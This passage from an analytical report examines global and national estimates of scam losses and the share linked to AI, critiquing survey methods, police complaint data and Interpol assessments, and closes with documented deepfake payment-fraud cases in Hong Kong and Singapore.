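The $64.8 billion estimate is based on only about $606,000 in reported losses, which is the 558 American victims multiplied by their average loss. Each American respondent stands for about 107,000 adults, so one more person reporting a loss of $100,000 would have added almost $11 billion, and one reporting $606,000 would have doubled the total. A single answer has even more influence in China and India, where each of the 1,000 respondents stands for roughly a million adults and a reported loss of $10,000 adds about $10 billion.

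Some people do lose sums like these, especially to investment fraud, and chance largely determines whether a sample of 1,000 includes one of them. Other large answers are mistakes, such as an extra zero or the wrong currency. GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, which explains a later change of method, acknowledges that some victims also confuse the profits scammers promised them with the money they lost.

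To limit the damage from such errors, Opinium removed at least the top 2 per cent of reported amounts, and up to 5 per cent in countries with many extreme answers. Suppose that 98 of 100 victims lost $500 each and the other two lost $50,000 each. Removing the top 2 per cent lowers the average loss from $1,490 to $500 and the national estimate by about two-thirds. The lower estimate is right if the two large answers were mistakes, but if they were true, it leaves out most of the money that scammers took.

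The exclusions may also have removed much more than 5 per cent of the victims. According to GASA, the 5 per cent level meant removing up to 50 respondents, which is 5 per cent of a full national sample of 1,000. In a country where 230 respondents lost money, that would be more than a fifth of the victims. GASA gives neither the total before these exclusions nor a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how much the result depends on Opinium's cutoff.

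### Results that are hard to believe

One way to test the method is to compare its results for individual countries. GASA's figures put losses at about 11 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in both Nigeria and Kenya, compared with 2.5 per cent in Pakistan, the next highest, and 0.2 per cent in the United States.

In Kenya, 53 per cent of respondents had lost money. For losses to add up to 11 per cent of GDP, the average victim must have lost about a fifth of the country's annual output per adult. The equivalent for an American victim is about 1 per cent. An average loss that large across half of Kenya's adult population is not believable. The most likely explanation is that Kenyans on online survey panels are much better off than most Kenyans, and that the calculation applied their losses to everyone. Currency conversion errors could also have contributed.

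These two countries have little effect on the total, because 11 per cent of their combined GDP is around $40 billion, less than a tenth of the $442 billion. The differences among rich countries are more worrying. The average Austrian victim reported losing $2,885 and the average Swedish victim $153, a nineteenfold difference between two countries with similar incomes. Losses came to 0.7 per cent of GDP in Belgium and 0.02 per cent in Sweden. Swedes may be better protected, but a few large reported losses in one sample, or stricter exclusions in another, could produce the same gap.

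GASA writes that Japanese victims had the highest average loss, yet Japan is missing from its chart of the highest averages, presumably because the chart leaves out markets where too few respondents had lost money. If so, GASA may still have used an average it considered too unreliable to print when it calculated the total, scaling it up to a country with more than 100 million adults.

### Which losses the total includes

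Interpol gives the $442 billion as the cost of fraud in 2025, but most of the losses probably happened in 2024. Opinium surveyed Americans between 26 February and 14 March 2025, so about ten of the "last 12 months" it asked about fell in 2024. GASA does not list the survey dates for the other markets, but Denmark's survey must have been early too, since GASA's *State of Scams in Denmark 2025* (2025) appeared in May. The global results were published on 7 October, according to GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025). Interpol seems to have mistaken the year of publication for the year of the losses.

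GASA's summary of findings describes the $442 billion as lost "worldwide", but its notes on method and its *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Policy Agenda 2026* (2026) limit the figure to the 42 markets. Those markets include China, India, the United States and Indonesia, and are home to most of the world's adults. They leave out more than 150 of Interpol's 196 member countries, so the world total for this kind of loss would be somewhat higher.

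A larger omission is fraud against companies, which Interpol's definition includes. GASA asked only about people's own money. A company that pays a forged $5 million invoice does not appear in the survey, nor does an insurer that pays a false claim.

The $442 billion figure leaves out businesses and most countries, so it underestimates losses from everything Interpol calls financial fraud. It may well overestimate losses among individuals in the countries surveyed, because some national samples look unrepresentative and the survey probably counted too many victims. Nobody has measured these errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

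### Why the total fell from $1.03 trillion

A year earlier, GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put losses at $1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 respondents. The drop from that figure to $442 billion appears to show fraud falling by 57 per cent.

The drop between GASA's 2024 and 2025 estimates does not show that losses fell, because the method changed in several ways at once. For the 2024 edition, GASA extrapolated its survey results to the world's population. For 2025, it counted only the 42 markets surveyed. It also hired Opinium, which introduced quotas, cleaned the data more thoroughly and removed the highest amounts. GASA urges caution in comparing the figures with earlier years, and does not show how much of the drop came from each change.

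Both numbers remain in use. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study of scam centres published in March 2026, the same month as Interpol's assessment, put the proceeds of scams and fraud in 2024 at more than $1 trillion. Since GASA's American respondents were also describing mostly 2024, the two publications give very different totals for nearly the same period. By October the newer figure had been misstated in the headline of PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), though the page's summary gives the correct $442 billion.

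### The 2026 edition

GASA changed its method again for 2026, this time mainly in how it establishes that someone lost money. According to GASA, respondents first say whether they encountered a scam, then whether they interacted with the scammer, and then whether the interaction cost them money. Those who report a loss choose a range and later give an exact amount. Anyone whose answer falls in the top half of the losses reported in 2025 has to confirm or correct it. GASA discards contradictory answers. It also discards losses larger than the household's annual income, unless the respondent reports going into debt or gives a convincing explanation.

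The income rule is an improvement on removing a fixed percentage of the highest amounts, because a true loss of $50,000 can now stay in the data. It doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. In GASA's worked example for France, 129 of 2,410 respondents lost an average of €1,573, or about €203,000 between them, and GASA scales this up to €4.65 billion. (The published total is about 2 per cent higher than its own factors produce, which GASA doesn't explain.)

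The global results, released on 19 November 2026, come from 58,900 adults in 42 markets. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026) found that 9 per cent of adults had lost money to scams in the past year, compared with 23 per cent in the 2025 edition. Three-quarters had encountered a scam, although the headline of GASA's press release for the study, *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), gives the figure as nearly two in three. The short summary gives no worldwide total for losses, but national results show that the new method has unpredictable effects.

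| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who lost money, all markets | 23% | 9% |
| Adults who lost money, United States | 22% | 9% (including loss of data) |
| Total losses, New Zealand | NZ$3 billion | NZ$503.5 million |
| Total losses, Denmark | DKK 6.9 billion | DKK 10.1 billion |

New Zealand's estimate of scam losses fell by five-sixths, although the share of adults who encountered a scam rose only from 82 to 83 per cent. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) attributes the fall to the change of method and notes that the new estimate depends on 90 survey answers. The earlier edition, GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand* (2025), put the average loss at NZ$3,352. If the 90 answers came from everyone in the 2026 sample who had lost money, the share of adults who lost money fell to a third of its previous level and the average loss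 roughly halved, to about NZ$1,700.

Denmark's estimate rose by almost half under the same stricter method. This may be because fewer Europeans now count as victims but their average loss is larger, since large losses now stay in the data if they pass the checks. GASA's *Three in Four Europeans Hit by Scams* (2026) gives an average loss of $2,735 across Europe. In the 2025 edition's list of the highest averages, Austria was the only European country above that level. Fraud in Denmark may also have risen, but comparing the two editions can't confirm that.

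GASA now estimates losses of $136.5 billion in Asia, based on a survey of 17,460 adults in 13 markets. The UN estimates that transnational online scams caused losses of up to $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Daily Star's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to $114 billion in 2025* (2026). The similar size of the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but they cover different countries, as GASA includes India and Pakistan and the UN does not, and the UN figure is the top of a range.

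The new edition is also a better source for losses in 2025 than the one Interpol cited. Its fieldwork in New Zealand ran from 16 March to 13 April 2026, so about nine of the 12 months the survey covered there fell in 2025. The new edition wasn't available to Interpol because Interpol published its assessment on the day that fieldwork began.

### What other surveys found in the United States

The best check on GASA's 2025 method comes from the United States, where other organisations have asked similar questions. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 5,100 adults for the Stop Scams Alliance and published the results in *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). Gallup's $68 billion is close to GASA's estimate of $64.8 billion, which at first seems to confirm GASA's figure.

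But the two organisations reached similar totals from very different numbers of victims and average losses. Gallup found that 6 per cent of adults, or 15 million people, had been victims, losing about $4,500 each. GASA found four times as many victims, 22 per cent of adults or 59.6 million people, with a quarter of the average loss, about $1,090. GASA's removal of the highest amounts probably made its average too low, while its broad questions made its number of victims too high. The agreement between the totals seems to be mostly luck. Gallup also asked about a different period, 2025.

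Two more surveys suggest that GASA's number of victims was less accurate than Gallup's. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17 per cent of 4,682 adults had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, including those who later got it back. That figure appears to cover any time in their lives. NORC, the research organisation that ran the survey, recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses instead of accepting volunteers. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reported a separate poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which about 3 in 10 adults had lost money or personal information to scams. If only 17 per cent of Americans have ever lost money this way, 22 per cent cannot have done so in a single year. Even allowing for differences in wording, GASA's 2025 figure is very probably too high. The 9 per cent in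 GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) is much closer to Gallup's figure.

Gallup's total of $68 billion is also uncertain, perhaps by tens of billions. Six per cent of its sample is only about 300 people, and a few large losses must account for much of the money. When Gallup asked about whole households, nearly half of those affected had lost more than $500, according to Thomson-DeVeaux, so the typical loss was around $500, a ninth of the average. Both surveys still support the more modest conclusion that Americans lose far more to scams than they report. According to Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), its estimate is more than four times what victims reported to the federal authorities.

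### What victims can say about AI

The survey results don't show how much of the money scammers stole using AI. Opinium sorted scams by their story, such as a fake shop or a fake romance, and GASA reports no 2025 results from questions about AI. AI comes up only in the essays by companies and officials. Readers therefore can't calculate the cost of AI-enabled fraud by combining the $442 billion with the 4.5 figure, because neither source measures the share of fraud that uses AI.

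When GASA announced the $136.5 billion estimate for Asia at its Bangkok summit in November 2026, it again warned of growing threats from AI (Saiyasombut, 2026, *Estimated US$136.5b lost to scams, fraud across Asia in past year*). The loss calculation that GASA describes for 2026 has no step that identifies scams involving AI.

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which sells identity checks and risk data to companies, did ask about it. For *After the scam* (2026), LSEG surveyed more than 21,000 adults online in 14 markets in November and December 2025. Scammers had directly targeted 26 per cent of them over two years, and 42 per cent of those targeted had lost money. About 11 per cent of all respondents had therefore lost money over two years, which is another sign that GASA's figure of 23 per cent in a single year was too high, although the two surveys covered different countries.

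One in five respondents said they had encountered AI-enabled scams, according to the summary by LSEG (2026). Many were probably thinking of a fake celebrity advertisement they had scrolled past or a suspicious call they had ignored. It is less likely that they all meant being targeted personally, since AI would then have played a part for about three-quarters of all the people targeted. Respondents also judged for themselves whether AI was involved. People can usually recognise a crude deepfake, but they are unlikely to know that a language model wrote a well-phrased text message, and some may blame AI for a scam that a person carried out by hand.

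The one-in-five figure is therefore good evidence that many people believe they have encountered AI in a scam, but it does not reliably show how often criminals use it. It also does not measure whether these scams took more money. Researchers could ask victims how the scammer contacted them, whether they saw a video or heard a familiar voice, and how much they lost, and then compare losses within the same type of scam. This would provide some evidence of whether cloned voices and faces are linked to larger losses, but it would miss most of the unseen work that criminals can give to AI, such as choosing targets, translating scripts and drafting replies.

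## Losses reported to police, banks and regulators

Police and regulators mostly count the people who come to them, rather than seeking out victims as survey researchers do, so their totals omit anyone who doesn't report a loss. But these totals capture very large losses better than surveys do, because someone who loses $300,000 is much more likely to appear among a million complaints than in a sample of 2,500 adults.

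The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime through a website, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). People who file a complaint say what happened and how much they lost. FBI analysts review some complaints and can change the crime type or adjust the loss. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complainants reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent from $16.6 billion in 2024, the figure Interpol used in its assessment.

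About $17.7 billion of the total came from what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud, and the rest includes losses from data breaches and ransomware. People outside the United States reported almost $1.6 billion of the total.

The FBI may also count some money twice. It removes duplicate losses "as much as possible" when someone files more than one complaint, but some are hard to spot. Victims of recovery scams, where a criminal offers to get stolen money back for a fee, reported losing $1.4 billion. The FBI warns that this figure can include losses from the original scam, which victims may have already reported.

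Crime categories also cause confusion. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a romance-baiting case has to go under either investment fraud or romance fraud. The FBI also changes its list of crime types. In 2025 it added charity fraud and began to label complaints that mention AI, so it has no earlier AI figures for comparison.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, separately received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC puts the increase from 2024 at about 25 per cent. A victim can report the same loss to both agencies, so adding their totals would count some losses twice.

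The total for 2024, $12.5 billion, was also 25 per cent higher than the year before, even though the number of reports barely changed. The FTC explains that the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. About 40 per cent more people reported a loss, so the average loss fell by roughly a tenth. In the FBI's figures for investment fraud in 2025, complaints rose by 52 per cent and losses by 32 per cent, so the average loss fell there too. In both cases total losses grew because more people reported them. Scammers may have reached more people, or more of their victims may have decided to report.

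The British trade association UK Finance totals the fraud that banks and card companies record. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and the number of cases rose 11 per cent to 4.06 million, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). The average loss was only about £315 per case, partly because UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, and one person can have several. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the association sometimes revises earlier figures and has no comparable data on authorised fraud before 2020.

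Losses from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Since total fraud losses rose by only 4 per cent, losses from unauthorised fraud, such as payments with stolen card details, must have fallen. AI could have caused this shift by making it easier to deceive people, but so could banks getting better at blocking stolen cards. City AM treats the large share of scams that begin online as a sign of AI use, although a scammer can post a fake advertisement without any AI.

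### Adjusting for victims who don't report

According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), the FTC estimated that Americans lost $196 billion to fraud in one year, including unreported losses. They reported $12.5 billion for 2024, about 6 per cent of that estimate. The same article puts the share of victims who report at only 2 to 6.7 per cent.

Estimates like this depend heavily on whether people with large losses report more often than people with small ones. Suppose victims report $10 billion, of which $8 billion comes from losses above $10,000. If they report 6 per cent of the money lost, whatever the size of the loss, the true total is $167 billion. If they report half of the money in losses above $10,000 and 6 per cent of the rest, the total is $49 billion. Someone who has lost their savings is probably more willing to fill in a long form than someone who has lost $40 to a fake shop,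 though shame may keep some of the worst-affected victims silent.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) uses a smaller adjustment. The group multiplies the FBI's total for 2025 by about seven, which assumes that victims report about a seventh of the money they lose. It applies almost the same multiple to AI-related losses and says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". But the FBI applies its AI label to complaints that it already counts in its total, so the $148 billion already includes the $6.3 billion.

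Marrinan's essay for Thomson Reuters, which argues that blockchain companies underestimate crime, mistakenly gives $16.6 billion as the losses from cryptocurrency scams in 2024. That is the FBI's total for all internet crime. Cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI were $11.4 billion in 2025, 22 per cent more than in 2024, so the correct figure for 2024 is about $9.3 billion. Even that includes some crimes other than scams, such as extortion.

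The error undermines the essay's main comparison. Marrinan says the FBI figure is 67 per cent higher than Chainalysis's estimate and 55 per cent higher than TRM Labs's, which implies estimates of about $9.9 billion and $10.7 billion. The correct FBI figure, $9.3 billion, is slightly lower than both, so the gap Marrinan set out to explain disappears. There may still be a real gap, since the companies trace payments from all over the world and most of the FBI's complainants are American. Marrinan also assumes that victims report only 15 per cent of their losses, and so estimates true losses of $110 billion. The same calculation with the correct figure gives $62 billion.

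### Reported losses and the survey estimate

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey estimated American losses at $64.8 billion. The survey mainly covered 2024, so that year's official totals are the fairest comparison. Its estimate is about four times the FBI's $16.6 billion and five times the FTC's $12.5 billion. The two official totals add up to less than half of the survey's estimate, even without subtracting losses reported to both agencies.

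Under-reporting explains much of the gap, but the official data and the survey also cover different losses. The survey implies that 59.6 million Americans lost about $1,090 each. The FBI received only about a million complaints in 2025, but the average loss was $20,699, about 19 times as much. Most victims in the survey probably lost small sums that they never considered reporting to the FBI. The survey also seems to have overcounted victims, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

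The survey misses large losses that the FBI records. In 2025, 18,589 people told the FBI that they had lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency. A random sample of 2,500 American adults would have about a one in six chance of including any of them. If it did include one, the polling company might well have removed the answer as an extreme value. Both the survey and the official totals could therefore be too low for large losses, while the survey is too high for small ones. The FBI's total also includes business email compromise, which the survey left out and which cost victims $2.8 billion in 2024.

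### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI in its annual report for the first time in its 25 years in the report for 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses.

A complaint gets the AI label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that the criminal used AI. The label therefore covers a complaint from a victim who recognised a deepfake of a celebrity, but it could also cover one from a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" platform run entirely by hand, or who had only asked a chatbot about the scam, as many in TRM Labs' scam reports had.

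Elsewhere in its report, the FBI describes these complaints more confidently than its definition allows. It refers to losses from business email compromise "involving AI" and from romance scams "with a likely AI-nexus", and the amounts match those in its tables of AI references. It also compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the other investment scams may not have used AI.

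SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure probably understates losses to scams that used AI, because victims often can't tell that AI was used. But it isn't strictly a minimum, since some of the complaints it covers may not have involved AI. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the figure to allow for unreported crime, which corrects for victims who never complain but not for those who complain without mentioning AI.

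The FBI does not explain some gaps and inconsistencies in its tables. They assign a crime type to only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, although those 13,496 account for $799 million of the $893 million in losses. One table puts the AI-related losses that also involved cryptocurrency at $659 million, while another gives $742 million. At least 74 per cent of AI-related losses therefore involved cryptocurrency, compared with 54 per cent of losses overall.

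### Whether AI-related complaints involve larger losses

The FBI's figures also allow a rough test of whether AI makes fraud more profitable. AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $39,900, twice the $20,300 average for all other complaints. Like the comparison behind the 4.5 figure, however, this one is between groups with different mixes of fraud. Investment fraud, which is unusually costly, makes up 32 per cent of the AI-related complaints that have a crime type but only 9 per cent of the others. Comparing complaints of the same type gives very different results.

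| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 7.3% | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 1.0% | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Romance and similar | 626 | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Technical support | 574 | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
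| Employment | 691 | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,600 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.4% | $1,700 | $1,400 |

The average loss was 24 per cent higher in AI-related investment complaints than in other investment complaints. In romance and technical-support complaints, it was about a quarter lower when AI was involved. The gap for business email compromise is large, but there were only 135 AI-related complaints, so a few big thefts could have produced it.

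Once crime type is taken into account, AI-related complaints involved average losses about a fifth larger than other complaints, rather than twice as large. If they had involved the same average loss as other complaints of the same type, their losses would have totaled about $660 million instead of $799 million.

Even this remaining fifth may not be an effect of AI. People who lose a lot may write longer complaints and have more reason to mention everything they suspect. But the other complaints include scams in which victims didn't notice the use of AI, which could hide a real difference.

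These figures don't contradict the 4.5 ratio, which compares revenue per scam operation rather than loss per complaint. They fit the earlier finding that scams linked to AI sellers received more payments but not noticeably larger ones, and they give little support to the idea that AI greatly increases what each victim loses.

### Why AI often goes unrecorded

Victims seldom know whether a language model wrote the messages they received. The FBI says that investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations. Each victim sees only one, so they can't notice any repetition across conversations that would reveal the use of AI.

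Voices and faces leave more clues, but the clues usually don't last. The FBI describes fake job applicants whose lips don't quite match the sound and whose coughs and sneezes don't show on the video. An employer might notice these flaws in a recorded interview. A grandparent who takes a panicked phone call normally has no recording, and a bad line can hide the flaws. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to scams that imitated a loved one in distress, a category in which the FBI says criminals use voice cloning. Many of these victims probably couldn't tell whether they had heard a cloned voice or a good actor.

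Police usually start from the same information, along with the bank accounts, phone numbers or cryptocurrency addresses that the criminals used. These details help police follow the money but reveal little about how the criminals produced a message. To establish that, investigators generally need the offenders' devices, software accounts or purchase records, which they seldom get when the offenders are abroad. Investigators also have little reason to look, because taking money by deception is a crime whether or not AI wrote the script.

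Researchers could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of solved cases in which police had seized the offenders' computers. Criminals who get caught may use less advanced methods than those who don't, but investigators would see the tools directly instead of relying on victims' guesses.

### Interpol's 55 per cent figure for Africa

Interpol published a much higher figure for Africa in August 2026. Interpol (2026) links AI to "more than half of cybercrime in Africa" in the headline of its press release, and states in the first sentence that AI "is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes". The second claim is stronger, because an investigator could link AI to a crime without AI having affected the outcome. Muncaster (2026) goes a little further in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, calling the 55 per cent "AI-driven cybercrime".

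Interpol sent a survey to 49 African member countries for its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), and 36 replied. Response rates ranged from 56 per cent in East Africa to 94 per cent in West Africa. Interpol then compared the answers with data from security companies such as Fortinet and TrendAI. ITWeb Africa's *AI transforms Africa's cybercrime economy* (2026) describes the 55 per cent as a share of the cybercrimes that the surveyed countries reported in 2025.

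If so, the figure depends on how well national authorities can recognise AI, and Interpol gives reasons to doubt that they can do so reliably. It says that national cybercrime units often lack the technical capability to respond effectively to incidents involving AI-generated content, and that AI readiness in law enforcement is "alarmingly low". In its discussion of ransomware, it says that 89 per cent of the countries that replied described under-reporting as a pervasive problem. Some of the survey's other questions were about impressions, such as the "perceived presence" of scam centres. An estimate based on impressions would be useful, but it would show how common officials believe AI to be rather than how many case files involve it.

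The security companies' data can't settle the matter. Their software counts malicious files, infected computers and suspicious emails, which can confirm that an attack took place but rarely show how the criminal prepared it.

The FBI's 2.2 per cent and Interpol's 55 per cent can't be used to compare how much African criminals and those who target Americans use AI. The FBI counts complaints that mention AI, while Interpol's figure appears to reflect officials' judgement. Interpol's figure also covers all cybercrime. Online scams, identity theft and financial fraud, and business email compromise made up only 41 per cent of the reported cases in its survey. The rest included sextortion, ransomware and data breaches, so readers can't work out the share of fraud that involved AI.

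### Why 55 per cent of cases is not 55 per cent of losses

Some types of crime are common but cost each victim little, so a category's share of cases can differ greatly from its share of losses. If 55 of 100 crimes used AI and took $1,000 each, while the other 45 took $10,000 each, AI would be involved in 55 per cent of the crimes but only 11 per cent of the losses. In the FBI's figures, extortion accounts for 13 per cent of the AI-related complaints that have a crime type, but for less than half a per cent of their losses.

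Even an accurate estimate of the share of losses involving AI would not show how much money criminals took *because of* AI. A scammer who uses a chatbot to correct the grammar in a fake invoice might have fooled the same company without it.

Interpol reported that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. News Central's *Africa Loses $484 Million to AI-Driven Cybercrime* (2026) attributes the whole amount to AI in its headline, but Interpol attributes the increase primarily to "AI-facilitated scams, credential harvesting, and automated social engineering campaigns". Criminals can steal passwords or send messages automatically without AI.

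Interpol's footnote for the loss figures cites Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* rather than the survey. Interpol appears to have consulted that report in December 2025, before the year was over. In the same paragraph, it estimates at least $5 billion in direct economic damage across Africa in 2025, more than ten times the $484 million in reported losses. The reported losses are a small part of the total and could rise quickly if police identified more of it.

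One case may account for the entire increase. The number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000 along with the losses, so the average loss per victim stayed at about $5,500. Interpol also describes a Zambia-based network that took $300 million from 60,000 victims before police dismantled it in 2025. Interpol doesn't say whether the $484 million includes this network. If it does, the remaining cases came to $184 million and 27,000 victims, slightly less than in 2024. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a general surge in cybercrime, let alone one caused by AI.

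### The assessment for Asia and the South Pacific

Interpol's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* draws on replies from 18 countries and information from companies, past police operations and published sources. Interpol released it in June 2026, but it covers January 2024 to March 2025, so it contains little information about the current use of AI.

More than half of the countries that replied said cybercrime made up over 30 per cent of the crime they recorded. In the subheading of its press release, Interpol (2026) restates this as cybercrime accounting for over 30 per cent of all recorded crime "across the region". The survey doesn't support that, because it counts every country equally regardless of population, and nearly half of the countries that replied may have given a lower share.

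Interpol's list of main trends supports the "rapid growth" of AI-driven cybercrime with a figure from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which found a 600 per cent increase in discussions of deepfakes between February and June 2024 on criminal forums and Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian offenders. The increase shows that criminals had become much more interested in deepfakes, but some of them may have been advertising tools that nobody bought or asking whether the tools worked. The list also mentions several high-profile cases in which criminals impersonated executives to get fraudulent payments approved, but it does not give the share of crimes or losses that involved AI.

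Other figures in the list are hard to trace. Interpol says scam centres in countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar have generated close to $40 billion a year, but the footnote leads to an article about a ransomware attack on an Indonesian data centre. Interpol also reports 135,000 ransomware attacks across Asia and the South Pacific, citing an article whose headline gives that number for Southeast Asia alone.

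## Cases of cloned voices and faces in Asia-Pacific payment fraud

Police have examined a handful of individual frauds closely enough to describe how AI was used. The best-known examples in Asia and the Pacific are a form of business email compromise (BEC) in which an employee sees or hears a fake executive before sending company money. According to Interpol's March 2026 assessment, criminals in high-value cases in the region now use deepfake audio to imitate chief executives or chief financial officers "during real-time phone calls", which gets them past a company's usual checks. Interpol does not name any such case.

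### The source of Interpol's claim

The reference number at the end of Interpol's paragraph doesn't match any footnote in the assessment. The only footnote on that page cites Interpol's *Asia and South Pacific Cyberthreat Assessment Report*, published in August 2024, so this is presumably the source Interpol meant.

The 2024 report does not mention deepfakes or cloned voices, and it describes BEC as a crime committed by email. Its discussion of AI in scams is about writing. Countries that answered Interpol's questionnaire reported AI-generated phishing emails, and Interpol repeats an estimate that AI can produce a deceptive email in five minutes, while a criminal working without it takes an average of 16 hours.

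The 2024 report does support the paragraph's point about fraud-as-a-service. It describes Classiscam, a network on Telegram whose chatbot generates phishing links and fake payment pages. Interpol may have intended the footnote to cover only that point.

Interpol's claim about cloned voices could still be true, since member countries send it information that it doesn't publish. But little public evidence supports the words "real-time". In the faked meetings that police have explained, the criminals played recordings. Unlike a recording, a live imitation might be able to answer an unexpected question.

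### How a faked call leads to a payment

The fraud usually begins with a WhatsApp message or an email to someone who can move company money. The sender poses as a senior executive and raises an urgent, confidential matter, such as an acquisition. European authorities have told Interpol that business email compromise (BEC) offenders study a company's hierarchy, its payments and the way its staff communicate before they make contact.

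A second impostor, often posing as a lawyer, may then ask the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement makes the project look official and gives the employee a reason not to tell colleagues, who might recognise the fraud.

The employee then joins a call, where people who seem to be the company's leaders confirm what the messages said, by voice or on video. The criminals don't have to discuss payment details on the call, because they can send them afterwards.

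The first payment often goes to an account in the same country, which the criminals control through a money mule (someone who opens or lends an account for them). Interpol reports that in Europe, local accounts are less likely to trigger the warnings banks apply to international transfers. The criminals then send the money abroad or convert it into cryptocurrency, sometimes within a day or two.

The company's checks fail when the employee treats the call as confirmation of the message, because both come from the same criminals. If the employee instead phones the executive on a number the company already has, the fraud will usually fail. Requiring two people to approve a payment helps only if each of them checks separately. The company's computer security may be irrelevant, because the criminals don't need to break into anything if an authorised employee makes the payment.

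### Faked video conferences in Hong Kong

The table lists four frauds in which police believe criminals used deepfakes, then three in which police have not mentioned deepfakes. Amounts are in US dollars.

| Case | How the criminals posed | Amount sent | Reported as recovered | How the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | Video conference with deepfakes | $25.6 million | None | Employee contacted head office |
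| Trading company, Hong Kong, May 2024 | Video conference with deepfakes | About $0.5 million | None | Not stated |
| Multinational company, Singapore, March 2025 | Video conference with deepfakes | $0.5 million | All | Criminals demanded a second payment |
| Businessman, Singapore, May 2026 | Video conference with deepfakes | $3.8 million | None | Victim contacted the real official |
| Company, Singapore, April 2026 | WhatsApp call | $36.3 million | $20.8 million | Chief executive asked the real chairman |
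| Commodity firm, Singapore, July 2024 | Email | $42.3 million | Over $40 million | Supplier had not received its money |
| Commodity firm, Singapore, April 2026 | Email | $6.6 million | All | Supplier had not changed its account |

The largest deepfake fraud in the table targeted Arup, a British engineering company. The South China Morning Post reported that an employee in Arup's Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction in mid-January 2024, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). After a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. The employee then contacted head office and discovered the fraud, according to the law firm Stewarts.

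Hong Kong police concluded that the criminals had prepared the conference in advance. Free Malaysia Today's *Deepfake scam video costs Hong Kong company US$26mil* (2024) reports that a senior officer, Baron Chan, told reporters the criminals had found YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the employee and the fraudster did not interact during the meeting. The fraudster ended it on a pretext and continued with the payment instructions by instant message.

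The government presented this as what police "believed" after their investigation. It did not say whether police had a recording of the meeting or worked out the method from the employee's description and the public videos. Accounts also differ on how many people the criminals faked. Chan said that everyone except the employee was an impostor, while Stewarts mentions a deepfake only of the chief financial officer. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, according to the University of Hong Kong's *UK engineering firm Arup falls victim to £20m deepfake scam*, but the company may have been relying on what police had told it.

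The trading company's case in May 2024 was similar. A staff member received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office, then spent almost 30 minutes in a video conference. The fake executive told the staff member to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police believed that the criminals had altered public videos and played them during the meeting. Someone called into a meeting with a senior executive may not expect to say much, which could explain why the staff member didn't notice the recordings for that long.

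### Two cases in Singapore

On 24 March 2025, someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp about a regional restructuring. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), a supposed lawyer then called to stress confidentiality, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The criminals had planned a video conference for 26 March but moved it to 25 March, which left the director less time to think.

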